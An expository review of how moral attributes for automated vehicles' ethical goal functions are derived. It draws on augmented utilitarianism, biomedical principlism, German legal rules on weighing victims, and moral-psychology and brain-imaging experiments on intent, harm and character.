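Here s is the starting state, g the agent, a the action and s′ the outcome. The subscript e stands for the experiencer, whose culture, history and state of mind influence the score. Virtue ethics uses only the agent, deontology only the action and consequentialism only the outcome, while augmented utilitarianism can use all of them. In *Moral programming*, Aliman and Kester (2022) rename the four variables perceiver, agent, action and patient, where the patient is whoever the action is done to.

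The weighted sum that Gros and colleagues give as the simplest ethical goal function does not quite fit this scheme. It scores x, a state of the world, which is what Aliman and Kester object to in classical utilitarianism. The formula can include the legality of a manoeuvre only if x also includes how the vehicle brought the state about. The experiencer enters the formula only as the source of the weights.

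Aliman and Kester expect any such function to need revision, because people can always be wrong about morality. They describe a feedback loop for AI in public use. Legislators set the law, and the organisation operating the system encodes a moral model in it. The system then acts and explains its choices by showing what would have happened under alternatives. Legislators and the operator observe the results and revise the law or the model. Following the philosopher Karl Popper, they add that nobody can prove the starting point right, so it only needs to be reasonable and internally consistent.

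This weakens one of Gros and colleagues' complaints about the Moral Machine, that its nine factors lack much justification. If a starting list needs no proof, those nine might do for a first round. The more serious fault would be that players could not add to the list.

### From the hospital to the road

Gros and colleagues combine augmented utilitarianism with biomedical ethics to derive a list of attributes for vehicles. At the top level of their hierarchy, they sort attributes by whom or what they concern: the patient at risk, the vehicle's action, or the vehicle as agent. This division comes from dyadic morality, the psychological theory that people judge an act wrong when they see an agent harming a vulnerable patient. At the second level, they separate utility, cost and fairness, which they take from biomedical ethics, and they reach the attributes in two further steps.

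| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 (moral attribute) | Level 5 (instance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Physical harm | Severity; temporary or permanent damage |
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Psychological harm | Family status |
| Patient | Utility | Harm | Perceived vulnerability | Age, physical condition, gender |
| Patient | Utility | Social utility | Social status | Age, physical condition, profession, gender, family status |
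| Patient | Fairness | Liability | Moral responsibility | – |
| Patient | Fairness | Fair opportunity | Fair innings | Age |
| Action | Fairness | Liability | Legality | – |
| Action | Fairness | Fair opportunity | Lottery | – |
| Agent (car) | Cost | Timeliness | Time of arrival | – |
| Agent (car) | Cost | Financial cost | Self-preservation | – |

There are ten attributes, although the paper's abstract mentions eleven, which is the number of instances that the researchers built scenarios around.

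Gros and colleagues derive physical harm from the case of a doctor who has too little medicine. In biomedical ethics, utility includes medical need, or how urgently someone needs treatment. They interpret this need as the harm the patient will suffer without treatment. On the road, the equivalent is the damage a person will suffer if the vehicle takes a certain path. They call this category harm and divide it into physical harm, psychological harm and perceived vulnerability. Physical harm varies in severity and permanence.

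Moral responsibility comes from a more controversial part of medical ethics. Some people argue that patients can forfeit their claim to scarce care if they caused their own illness, for example by smoking or refusing a vaccine. Gros and colleagues classify this as the patient's liability, under fairness. In traffic, it applies to someone who creates a danger by crossing without looking or against a red light. Gros and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, who argues that an agent is morally required to shift a risk from a non-liable person to a liable one if it can.

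This idea may work better on the road than in the hospital. A smoker's illness appears decades later and has other possible causes, including addiction and poverty. A pedestrian who steps out against a red light creates the danger within seconds, in view of the vehicle's cameras. But the vehicle would still have to judge whether the pedestrian could have known better, since a small child or someone too confused to understand the lights could not.

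The analogy is looser for the cost branch. Doctors weigh the expense and risks of a treatment against its benefits. Gros and colleagues say a vehicle likewise has to weigh safety against its purpose of arriving intact and in reasonable time.

### What the analogy loses

Gros and colleagues chose medicine because its ethics is well established, concentrates on preventing harm and deals with life-and-death decisions under pressure. They compare a vehicle that must endanger either a child or an adult to a doctor who has medicine for only one of them. But a doctor who treats the child lets the adult die of an illness the doctor did not cause, while a vehicle that steers at the adult kills him. Principlism has separate principles for helping and for not harming, but the hierarchy merges them under utility, so it has no attribute for the difference between staying on course and swerving. The omission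 may not matter much for predicting choices, since Moral Machine players gave that difference little weight, but it matters more for a framework that is supposed to include deontology.

The wide acceptance of principlism also supports the list less than it seems to. Gros and colleagues report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, Emanuel and colleagues found the four principles insufficient for rationing and proposed more specific values, such as giving priority to the worst off. Most of the attributes that distinguish one pedestrian from another, such as fair innings and social utility, come from debates about rationing, which are much less settled than the principles.

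The derivation works worst for virtue ethics. Augmented utilitarianism assigns the agent component to virtue ethics, but the two attributes that Gros and colleagues put there are the time of arrival and the cost of repairing the car, neither of which describes character or intention. Perhaps no attribute could, since a car has no character. Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023) argue in *Automated Driving Without Ethics* that machines do not understand the values they work with and make no moral decisions, even if their actions have moral effects. On that view, the virtues that matter are those of the engineers and the owner.

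The hierarchy has another gap in the same place. Three entities and three second-level categories allow nine combinations, but the table fills only four, and the agent's fairness is one of those left empty. No attribute on the list records who caused a brake failure. Suppose the owner had skipped maintenance. If a jaywalker's carelessness can shift risk towards the jaywalker, the owner's negligence should be able to shift it towards the owner's car, for example by making the car more likely to crash into a wall.

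Lottery differs from the other nine attributes because it is a way of choosing. Gros and colleagues take it from the rule that doctors may draw lots when patients do not differ much in utility. A standard goal function never needs a lottery. In the invented example from the first section, the two actions scored 0.33 and 0.20, so tossing a coin between them would score 0.265 on average, which is worse than taking the better action. A lottery could score higher only if the function also gave points for a fair procedure. Augmented utilitarianism would allow this, since Aliman and Kester cite evidence that people value how a decision comes about as well as its result, but the simple weighted sum has no such term unless a designer adds it.

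The meaning of the legality attribute has changed. At first it meant that the vehicle's own action complied with the rules of the road. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) still lists it under the vehicle's action but illustrates it with pedestrians who cross at a red light. *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, December 2025) defines it as whether "the individual's behaviour violated traffic laws". On this definition, a pedestrian who crosses on red loses points for both illegality and moral responsibility, so decision analysts would call the list of attributes redundant. The list also no longer has an attribute for whether the vehicle itself breaks the law.

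### Autonomy, statues and electricity

In their 2024 paper, Gros and her co-authors name all four principles as the foundation for the attributes and say that autonomy ensures respect for personal freedom and individual decisions. The hierarchy covers beneficence and non-maleficence under utility, and justice under fairness, but it omits autonomy. The 2025 paper's conclusion nevertheless calls autonomy a "more context-dependent" factor, although the researchers tested no attribute of that name.

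Autonomy is hard to transfer because doctors respect it mainly by asking, and a vehicle cannot ask a pedestrian for consent. But people accept the risks of traffic to different degrees. A passenger chose to get into the vehicle, while someone on the sidewalk had no such choice. An attribute such as "accepted the risk" would capture this difference. It would also reflect whether someone is a passenger or a pedestrian, which the Moral Machine varied and the hierarchy omits. This omission is easy to overlook because the cars in Gros and colleagues' example scenarios are empty.

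Gros and colleagues also took two attributes from participants in their study, and they write that neither has an equivalent in biomedical ethics. They added environmental harm, which covers nature, animals and property, to the patient's branch, and energy efficiency to the car's costs.

These positions are awkward. A dog can be a patient in dyadic morality, but a statue can't, because it cannot suffer. Carbon emissions harm people, but no identifiable person in the scene, so Gros and colleagues listed them with the repair bill as a cost to the car. The problem starts at the top of the hierarchy, where a designer who asks who is at risk will quickly find the pedestrians but may never think of the climate. Aliman and Kester's original term, "outcome", would have covered the climate.

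### Can such a framework be non-normative?

Aliman and Kester insist that augmented utilitarianism is non-normative, meaning that it does not specify what anyone ought to do. In 2022 they called it an "empty structured scaffold", which users fill with moral parameters they choose. Gros (2026), in *Towards Societally Aligned Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles*, calls the framework meta-ethical, meaning that it concerns what morality is and how it works. But she also describes the attributes that fill it as "principlist", and principlism is a normative theory.

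The two descriptions are compatible up to a point. A linguist can take categories from a prescriptive grammar book, check whether people actually speak that way, and drop those that nobody follows. Similarly, a researcher can treat fair innings as a hypothesis about what people care about, even though it comes from medical ethics. The list remains descriptive as long as the evidence can change it. Gros and colleagues' participants could add attributes but could not really remove any, because the researchers hold that an attribute with a low score might still be relevant.

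Other commitments are harder to treat as hypotheses. Gros and her co-authors wrote in 2024 that augmented utilitarianism gives priority to minimising harm, so the framework has a moral priority built in. Aliman and Kester say that the framework identifies what society "should want" an agent to do if it wants to maximise expected utility. This is a conditional claim rather than a moral command, but many moral philosophers reject the idea that a society should maximise anything. Whatever the researchers intended, a vehicle that runs the function will use its output to determine whom to endanger.

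Aliman and Kester can reasonably claim that their framework lets society decide which attributes matter and how much. But they do take a position on who decides and how to combine the answers, and those are also normative questions.

Evans and colleagues are similarly modest about moral theory but more open about who chooses the attributes. They aim to accommodate the moral positions that people hold, not to say how moral theory requires vehicles to behave. In their approach, human experts identify the ethically salient features of a setting in advance, such as the fact that someone is the vehicle's passenger. The list is only as good as the experts' judgment, but it is clear who is responsible for an omission.

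### Who may strike an attribute out

A framework that records what people value will also record their prejudices. Social status is the clearest example. Gros and colleagues derived it from social utility. Medical ethicists have an argument for considering social utility during an epidemic, when saving a nurse may also save the nurse's future patients. This argument does not apply to Gros and colleagues' scenario in which a vehicle has to choose between a cashier and a lawyer. Nor does it justify including gender, which the table also lists as an instance of social status.

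The list even contains a principle against using gender, the fair opportunity rule, which holds that people should not gain or lose social benefits because of properties they did nothing to deserve. Gros and colleagues derive fair innings and the lottery from this rule but do not apply it to the other rows of their table. A weighted sum could not fully express the rule, because the rule forbids some considerations and a sum can only outweigh them, unless someone removes them from the sum.

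In its June 2017 report, the German ethics commission strictly prohibited any distinction between victims of unavoidable accidents by personal features, including age, gender, and physical or mental constitution. It also prohibited offsetting victims against one another, though it thought that programming vehicles to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. Those who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice people who are not involved, and vehicles must accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.

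Applying the ban to the table removes much of the patient's branch. It eliminates fair innings, because age is its only instance, and perceived vulnerability, because the commission names all three of its instances. Only profession and family status remain under social status, and these are presumably personal features too. If so, psychological harm also loses its only instance. Physical harm, moral responsibility and the attributes of the action and the car would remain, but the rule about uninvolved people requires an attribute that is not in the table.

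The commission's ban covers only unavoidable accidents. In one of Gros and colleagues' ordinary driving scenarios, a vehicle passes between two pedestrians on a narrow road, one of them in a wheelchair. Giving the wheelchair user more room sacrifices nobody, and the ban does not forbid it. A legislator might therefore reasonably allow an attribute in everyday traffic but exclude it in unavoidable accidents.

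The commission could only advise, but in 2021 German legislators put a similar ban into the Road Traffic Act, which does not allow automated vehicles to weigh human lives by personal characteristics when some danger to life is unavoidable. Gros and colleagues recommend the same division of labour. In their scheme, a moral authority, typically a legislature or another governing body, appoints the experiencers who represent society. The experiencers rate the attributes and propose new ones, and the legislator makes the final decision on which attributes to keep. The 2024 paper adds that regulators should check the results against existing law and ethical guidelines.

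This settles who decides but not on what grounds. If most experiencers approved of using social status as an attribute, augmented utilitarianism would give the legislator no reason to overrule them. Aliman and Kester want to reduce bias, for example by letting people experience possible futures in virtual reality before they judge them. But that mainly corrects mistaken predictions about how an outcome would feel, and someone can predict correctly and still think that a lawyer's life is worth more than a cashier's. A legislator who overrules such people needs a reason from elsewhere, such as a constitution that guarantees equal treatment, or a moral theory.

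Researchers also exclude attributes because an experiment can handle only a few. For the choice experiment they published in December 2025, Gros and colleagues kept physical harm, psychological harm, moral responsibility, fair innings and legality, and added environmental harm. They say the first five had consistently ranked as most relevant. They left out social status, which had come last in the earlier ratings, but also perceived vulnerability, which had come third in both critical and ordinary scenarios, ahead of three of the attributes they kept. The researchers may have dropped vulnerability because it was ambiguous, since they mention removing attributes for that reason. A legislator who saw only the finished goal function would not know that the public had rated vulnerability so highly.

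An attribute can also influence a system's decisions after it has been removed. Evans and colleagues imagine a coffee machine that has no concept of age or gender, yet serves young men and never old women. Vehicles could discriminate similarly. Gros and her co-authors point out that a system trained mostly on images of white people may be worse at recognising pedestrians with darker skin, who would then suffer more of the injuries. Because skin colour is not on anyone's list of attributes, a regulator would have to look for this in the accident figures.

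## Psychological experiments on what moral judgement responds to

Moral theories can suggest attributes, and psychologists can test whether people's judgements respond to them. The basic method is to write two versions of a short story that differ in only one feature and see whether readers judge them differently. If the researchers assign the versions to readers at random, a reliable difference in judgement must come from that feature.

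Psychologists call such a story a vignette. In a factorial vignette experiment, they vary several features and write a version for every combination, so three features with two settings each require eight versions. They can also check whether the effect of one feature depends on the others. Moral Machine players had to choose between two outcomes, but readers of a vignette usually rate a single act, so they don't have to favour anyone.

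### Jenny and the hot metal

*Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) used this method to separate what a person believes, what she wants and what happens. In one story, Jenny is welding with a partner in a sculpture class. Versions of the story vary whether she wants to burn her partner's hand or only to join the metal, whether she thinks the heat will reach her partner or that nobody will get hurt, and whether her partner is burned or happens to let go in time.

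Cushman wrote eight versions of a story for each of eight settings, 64 in total. Each participant read eight of them on a website and answered the same question about all eight on a seven-point scale. A different group of 160 people answered each question. The table shows how much of the variation in the average ratings each feature accounted for.

| Question | Belief that harm would follow | Desire to harm | Whether harm followed |
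|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame does she deserve? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The outcome hardly affected judgements of wrongness, but its share was about seven times as large for judgements of blame and punishment. Cushman illustrates the difference with two drunk drivers, Hal and Peter, who lose control on a snowy road. Hal hits a tree and Peter hits a girl. They seem to have behaved equally wrongly, but in Massachusetts Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison.

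In another experiment, Cushman changed the harmless ending. Jenny's partner still lets go in time, but then picks up a different piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. Whether Jenny caused the burn now accounted for 56% of the variation in blame. Readers blamed her less when her partner got burned by accident than when nobody got burned, even if she had tried to cause a burn. Cushman suggests that people judge in two ways at once. They start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and they also start from the act and ask what the person had in mind. People who find another cause for the harm clear Jenny, but when there is no harm they don't look for a culprit and judge only her bad intentions.

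A designer therefore has to decide which question the list is for. Software has to choose an action before anyone knows the outcome, so the results for wrongness and permissibility are more relevant to it than those for blame. The results for blame are more useful to a manufacturer who wants to know how the public will react after a crash. Jenny's belief is about harm, so the 3% doesn't show that harm hardly matters. The closest thing a vehicle has to that belief is a prediction that someone will get hurt.

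*Mental states* (Kupfer et al., 2026) still describes wrongness as depending mainly on mental states. It adds that people may infer from an outcome what someone must have been thinking. Someone who sees the burned hand may decide that Jenny knew the risk. Cushman tells readers what Jenny believed, which makes this inference less likely, but people judging a real crash are given no such statement.

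### What the percentages leave out

Belief, desire and outcome together account for 86% of the variation in judgements of wrongness. That figure covers only the variation that Cushman put into the stories, so it doesn't show that a list of these three attributes is nearly complete. Everything else stayed the same within each setting, and a feature that never varies cannot account for any variation, however much people care about it. If Jenny's partner had been a child in half of the versions, age might have had a large effect.

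The method can therefore show that a feature has a causal effect on judgement, but it cannot rule out that untested features do too. More stories help only if they vary a new feature, which someone must first think to test.

The percentages also can't be read as weights, because they depend on how far apart the researchers set the levels of each feature. Cushman's outcomes were injuries such as a burned hand or a broken ankle, and outcome might have accounted for a higher percentage if they had included death.

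An experiment can also show that a feature matters without showing why. For example, people judge killing as worse than letting someone die, and harm as a means to an end as worse than harm as a side effect. According to Cushman and Young (2011), the difference between acting and failing to act influences moral judgement mainly by changing how far people think someone caused the harm, while the difference between means and side effects works through judgements of intention. If they are right, swerving instead of staying on course matters partly because it affects judgements of causal responsibility, so a designer who lists both swerving and causal responsibility may count the same concern twice.

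### Is all of morality about harm?

In all of these stories someone is hurt or could have been. Gray, Young and Waytz (2012) think that harm is the essence of all moral judgement. According to their theory, dyadic morality, people have a mental template of wrongdoing made up of two minds, an agent who intends harm and a patient who suffers it. In this theory, people apply the template even to cheating, disobedience and incest.

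Schein and Gray (2017), in *The Theory of Dyadic Morality*, treat harm as something people perceive intuitively and in degrees, not as an objective fact. They predict that people will condemn an act more strongly the more it violates a norm, the worse it makes them feel, and the more harm they see in it. They also expect that seeing harm makes an act seem immoral (dyadic comparison) and that thinking an act immoral makes people see harm in it (dyadic completion). Gray, Schein and Ward (2014) reported experiments in which people saw victims even in supposedly victimless wrongs.

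The main rival is moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and others developed. It holds that people have several distinct moral concerns, usually listed as care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. On this view, according to an article in The Psychologist, harm is relevant to only some moral judgements, and people often cite it to justify a conclusion they have already reached.

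Schein and Gray claim to have refuted the theory using its own definitions and test stories. In *Making Sense of Moral Disagreement*, a post for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they cite studies of whether harm and purity involve different kinds of thinking, different emotions or different political groups. They conclude that the more closely an act matches the template of harm, the more robustly people condemn it. In one of these studies, Gray and Keeney argued that the usual purity stories were also stranger and less serious than the harm stories, so people may judge the two differently for reasons other than purity.

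Critics writing for SPSP ask whether a theory that reduces so many moral ideas to harm is too good to be true. Its broad definition of harm makes it hard to test. Suppose someone condemns a man for burning his country's flag alone at home, and says that the burning harms the nation. The perceived harm may have caused the condemnation, but the theory allows that the condemnation may also have caused the person to perceive harm. Experimenters would have to change the harm and nothing else to test whether it causes the condemnation, because a correlation between ratings of harm and ratings of immorality cannot show which caused the other.

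One template may also not fit every case. The template assumes an intentional agent, but Young and Saxe (2011) suggest that intent may not matter in all moral judgements. The two camps' views may be converging, though. In *The Affective Harm Account (AHA) of Moral Judgment*, Gray, MacCormack and colleagues (2022) try to combine perceived harm with feelings such as disgust, which researchers on purity have emphasised.

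Dyadic morality and moral foundations theory disagree about whether a list of moral attributes can be derived from harm alone or needs several roots. Suppose an automated vehicle finds a dead body on a narrow road and can either wait for an hour or drive over it. Many people would object to driving on, although the dead person can no longer suffer. If dyadic morality is right, they perceive harm to the deceased or the family, and a broad enough category of harm covers the objection. Under moral foundations theory, the objection may need its own attribute, such as respect for the dead. The choice matters in practice because software that measures psychological harm by the relatives' distress will count nothing against driving over the body if they will never find out.

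A designer should look for candidate attributes by starting from several roots, even if dyadic morality is true. Loyalty, for instance, raises the question of whether a car owes more to its own passengers than to strangers. People can reject a superfluous candidate later, but they cannot rate one that nobody proposed. Starting from several roots does risk double counting, and dyadic completion makes this risk worse. If people think a manoeuvre is wrong because it is illegal, they may also rate it as more harmful, and the formula would then count the illegality twice. Describing harm by the injuries that people are likely to suffer is safer than asking how harmful an action seems.

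### Agent, deed and consequence

In Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine's Agent-Deed-Consequence model, people quickly evaluate someone's character and intentions, the act, and its result, and combine these into an overall judgement. The three components correspond to virtue ethics, deontology and consequentialism. The judgement should be positive if all three are good and negative if all three are bad. Mixed cases are the interesting ones, such as when a well-meaning person does the right thing but causes a disaster.

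In *Deciphering moral intuition*, Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018) carried out the first direct test. They drafted seven stories but discarded five, because one was implausible, two confused readers, and in the other two, changing a component did not change readers' evaluation of that component as intended.

In one of the remaining stories, a man steps on a bloody needle and a doctor suspects syphilis. The man has been either loyal to his wife or unfaithful, and he either tells her about the suspicion or lies. Two weeks later he learns either that it was a false alarm or that he is ill, in which case his wife already has symptoms. The 525 participants, recruited online, rated all eight versions on a ten-point scale of moral acceptability. Telling the truth raised the rating by 4.44 points on average, loyalty by 1.86 and the good outcome by 0.55.

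The story may partly explain the weak effect of the outcome. The wife could have caught syphilis before her husband lied, so the lie may not have caused her illness. Cushman's results suggest that causation can matter a great deal. The question was also about "what the man did", which draws attention to the deed. In a second experiment, with 786 people, the researchers added a story about a hijacked aeroplane whose passengers either die or survive, and found that the strength of the three effects varied with the situation.

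Later studies of situations other than traffic also suggest that the deed matters. *Moral violations lead to demeaning*, which is about people who do or don't disclose that they have HIV, found a much larger effect for telling the truth (a regression coefficient of 1.82) than for a good outcome (0.31). *Cooperative behavior in the workplace* (Sattler, Dubljević and Racine, 2023) found that when the deed was bad, neither the agent's intentions nor the consequences seemed to make any difference.

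This last result is hard to reconcile with a weighted sum, in which a good consequence always adds the same amount. The syphilis story has the same problem to a lesser degree, because loyalty was worth about 1.2 points more when the man told the truth than when he lied. In Cushman's first two experiments, however, the effects of belief, desire and outcome were additive, or very nearly so. Whether a weighted sum is good enough seems to depend on the situation, so a designer has to test it on the decisions the system will make.

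### Why crash dilemmas leave out the driver's character

Dubljevic (2020), in *Toward Implementing the ADC Model of Moral Judgment in Autonomous Vehicles*, proposed building the model into self-driving cars. He and his co-workers think that research on crashes has neglected the agent. Pflanzer, Cecchini and colleagues (2025), in *Morality on the road*, explain that trolley-like dilemmas set rules against consequences and leave out virtue. They say that in everyday traffic it can matter whether a speeding driver is taking an injured person to hospital or fleeing after a robbery. The Moral Machine included a criminal, but as a possible victim, and players did not learn why the car was on the road.

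When a scenario leaves out the agent's character, readers may imagine it for themselves, so it may not stay constant. Dubljević and Racine think that unstated assumptions about the agent help explain why people judge the trolley problem and the footbridge problem differently. This may be less of a problem in the crash experiments, because a car with failed brakes and no driver gives people little to imagine. But without a driver, those experiments cannot show whether a driver's motives matter.

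Pflanzer and colleagues tested the model on 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy. In their intersection story, a caring or abusive parent who is late for the school run stops at a yellow light or speeds up. The child arrives on time or misses school because of a minor accident. In the pet story, a man who is kind or hostile to a stray dog drives his mother's cat to the vet. He obeys or ignores a stop sign, and arrives safely or has an accident. Each participant read one version of each story.

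*Goodness behind a wheel*, a follow-up from September 2026, used slightly adapted versions of the same two stories. In the first study, about half of the 457 ethicists read the stories and the rest watched them as animated clips. In the second, 146 students watched clips of five traffic situations on a 360-degree screen. The table shows how many points each component added to ratings of acceptability, again on a ten-point scale.

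| Study | Good character | Obeying the rule | Good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pflanzer and colleagues, text | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| *Goodness behind a wheel*, ethicists, text | 1.1 | −1.4 | 2.0 |
| *Goodness behind a wheel*, ethicists, video | 3.7 | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| *Goodness behind a wheel*, students, 360-degree video | 3.3 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

Character raised the ratings every time. The effects of the other two components were much less stable. In 2025 philosophers preferred drivers who obeyed the rule, but a year later ethicists who read almost the same stories preferred drivers who broke it. The researchers say they have no compelling explanation, but suggest that readers may have seen rolling through a stop sign as a mere breach of convention. The data may also be noisy, since the researchers excluded 339 of the 796 ethicists they recruited, mostly for incomplete or uniform answers.

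The support from 2025 is also weaker than it first appears. The statistical model explained about 49% of the variation in ratings of the intersection story but only about 8% for the pet story, so Pflanzer and colleagues dropped the pet story and repeated their tests without it. In the intersection story, the share of variation due to each component (omega squared) was 0.15 for the agent, 0.12 for the deed and 0.04 for the consequence. Stopping at the light raised the rating by 3.2 points for a caring parent but only 1.8 for an abusive one, so the effects of the components were not simply additive here either.

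### Do philosophers of every school agree?

Pflanzer and colleagues also sorted their participants into virtue ethicists, deontologists and utilitarians, and found no significant difference in how the groups weighed the three components. In a press release about the study, AlphaGalileo's *A New Test Can Help Driverless Cars Make ‘Moral’ Decisions*, Dubljević says that all the schools reached the same conclusions and that "we can generalize the findings".

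This goes too far. The researchers assigned people to schools by their answers to a short questionnaire, and only 37 of the 274 counted as deontologists. The 159 "virtue ethicists" rated the importance of consequences at 5.93 out of 7, almost as high as character (6.02) and higher than the "utilitarians" did (5.53). Many of them probably thought everything was important. Finding no differences between such groups is weak evidence that committed followers of rival theories agree, and even weaker evidence about the general public. *Goodness behind a wheel* also found no significant influence of moral theory among ethicists. Its three groups were of similar size, which makes it better evidence, but those ethicists converged on a different pattern.

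The driver in all these stories is human. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2024) report in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* that people judge a crash more harshly when a self-driving car causes it than when a human driver causes a comparable one. When a human and a machine cause a crash together, people tend to blame the human more. Weights estimated from stories about parents and pet owners might therefore not apply to a driverless vehicle. Pflanzer and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that their stories describe what happened, whereas a vehicle has to act on risks.

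### Three components are not yet a list

Gros and colleagues object that the Agent-Deed-Consequence model is too coarse to name attributes. The experiments support this objection, because a good agent is a faithful husband in one story, a caring parent in another, and in the aeroplane story someone who wants to protect the passengers instead of the stolen jewels. A designer who learns that "the agent" is worth two points still doesn't know whether to list honesty, kindness or a good reason for hurrying, because a single average doesn't show how much each one matters, if at all.

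The extreme descriptions of character add to the problem. *Goodness behind a wheel* concedes that they may have made the agent seem more important relative to the deed and the consequence. Someone who has just watched a parent abuse a child may rate everything that parent does as unacceptable, including stopping at a yellow light, in which case the large effect of character has little to do with driving.

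Pflanzer and colleagues offer a partial answer. They say the model has been tailored more specifically to automated vehicles than augmented utilitarianism has, and their traffic studies define the deed as whether the driver follows the rules of the road. They also propose giving each component a weight and a value between 0 and 1. But someone still has to decide what raises or lowers the value, which means naming attributes. For the deed, that attribute is roughly the legality attribute that Gros and colleagues already have.

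The model is more useful for finding gaps in a list. Gros and colleagues' hierarchy has no attribute for character, the component with the most consistent effect in the traffic studies. A car can still drive aggressively or considerately, and *Goodness behind a wheel* suggests using acceleration, braking and courtesy at intersections as substitutes for character. People readily infer character from behaviour. In the first study in *Inferences about moral character moderate the impact of consequences on blame*, participants who saw only people's choices rated the good agents' kindness at 0.73 on average and the bad agents' at 0.33. An experiment that varied tailgating, harsh braking and giving way separately could show which of them belong on the list.

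## What brain studies can and cannot add

People may see harm in a manoeuvre because they already think it is wrong, so it is hard to tell from their ratings whether legality and harm are two concerns or one concern measured twice. Brain studies might help to settle this.

Suppose that briefly disrupting one brain area made people more lenient towards drivers who break the law without endangering anyone, but didn't change their judgements of dangerous driving. This would suggest that the two judgements depend on partly separate processes, which would be a reason to list legality and harm separately. A scan showing different activity for the two features would be a weaker reason, because the activity might be a by-product of the judgement rather than part of its cause. Evidence that two features share a brain process would not be a reason to merge them. People may use the same general-purpose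 processes to assess the number of deaths and the years of life lost, but these would still be different reasons for sparing someone.

### Scanning people while they judge

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which rises where brain cells are more active. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene, Sommerville and colleagues, 2001) made the method famous in ethics. Its two experiments had nine participants each and used a set of 60 dilemmas. Some were "personal", such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, and others were "impersonal", such as diverting the trolley with a switch. The rest had no moral content, such as whether to take a bus or a train.

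Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, including parts of the medial frontal and posterior cingulate cortex, and less in areas linked to working memory. Greene and colleagues concluded that the thought of pushing someone engages emotion in a way that the thought of flipping a switch does not. For a designer, this suggests listing how a harm is caused separately from how large it is.

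Schaich Borg, Hynes and colleagues (2006) separated the features more carefully in *Consequences, Action, and Intention as Factors in Moral Judgments*. They scanned about two dozen people reading scenarios that differed in the amount of harm, whether it came from acting or from doing nothing, and whether it was intended. When the options differed only in the amount of harm, brain activity resembled that in comparable non-moral choices. Areas linked to emotion were more active when people could reduce the total harm only by acting harmfully themselves, and when harm was intended rather than unintended.

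This is some support for treating the amount of harm, action and intention as three separate attributes. Gros and colleagues' hierarchy for vehicles includes only the amount of harm. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues draw on the same study to warn that people use different cognitive processes when they choose between two actions than when they choose between acting and not acting. Researchers who collect preferences for AI systems usually offer two actions, such as giving a kidney to one patient or the other, so findings about trolleys may not apply to those choices.

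### Interfering with one process

In *The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment*, Young, Cushman and colleagues (2007) gave people in a scanner stories in which a character's belief and the outcome varied independently. In one story, Grace puts white powder in a friend's coffee. In some versions she thinks the powder is sugar and in others she thinks it is poison, and the friend either dies or is fine. The right temporoparietal junction, an area above and behind the right ear, is active when people think about other people's thoughts. It responded most when Grace believed she was poisoning her friend but no harm followed.

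A scan cannot show whether this activity contributes to the judgement. Young, Camprodon and colleagues (2010) tested that in *Disruption of the right temporoparietal junction with transcranial magnetic stimulation reduces the role of beliefs in moral judgments*. The technique uses a magnetic coil held against the head to briefly disrupt the brain tissue beneath. Eight people received 25 minutes of stimulation before judging such stories, and in a second experiment twelve people received half-second bursts while they judged. On other occasions they received the same stimulation at a nearby control site. They rated failed attempts to harm as more permissible when the junction was disrupted. Their ratings did not reverse, however, and their judgements of the other kinds of story changed little.

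This study comes closest of these to the ideal case, because disrupting one process changed mainly the judgements in which belief and outcome conflict. It supports listing what someone knew separately from what happened. For example, one pedestrian may step out against a red light after seeing the car, and another after misreading the signal. The attribute of moral responsibility could be split to distinguish them, though it would be hard to tell them apart with a camera. But the experiments had only twenty participants in total. Cushman had also found a large effect of belief two years earlier with a web questionnaire, so the stimulation study added evidence that belief works through a process of its own, but no new candidate attribute.

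Brain injuries provide a cruder test. Koenigs, Young and colleagues (2007), in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*, gave 50 scenarios to six patients with damage on both sides of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that is important for social emotions. The comparison groups were twelve patients with brain damage elsewhere and twelve healthy people. All three groups gave similar answers to impersonal dilemmas and to personal ones with an obvious answer. But the six patients approved of the harmful act much more often in hard personal dilemmas, such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers will not find and kill everyone in hiding.

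The pattern suggests that an aversion to harming someone directly is separable from a concern for the number of deaths. But Young, Bechara and colleagues (2010), in *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent*, found that patients with the same kind of damage were also unusually lenient about failed attempts to harm. So interfering with either of two brain areas changes judgements of intent, and damage to one of them also changes judgements of direct harm. If areas and attributes do not match one to one, we cannot derive a list of attributes from a map of the brain.

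### Does each moral category have its own pattern?

Hopp, Amir and colleagues (2023) used brain scans to study the dispute between dyadic morality and moral foundations theory. In *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology*, 64 people judged short descriptions of behaviour that violated either one of the moral foundations or only a social convention.

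In comparisons of average activity, moral violations of every kind engaged areas that people use to think about other minds. Software trained on the fine-grained patterns of activity could tell which moral foundation a violation involved. The distinguishing patterns were spread across the cortex, not confined to one spot per foundation, and they varied with participants' political views.

The shared brain activity fits the idea of a common template involving two minds, while the distinct patterns fit the idea of several foundations. The second inference needs more caution, because pattern-recognition software can pick up on any consistent difference between the stories. Someone who reads about a disgusting act imagines different things from someone who reads about cheating, even if both acts seem wrong for the same reason.

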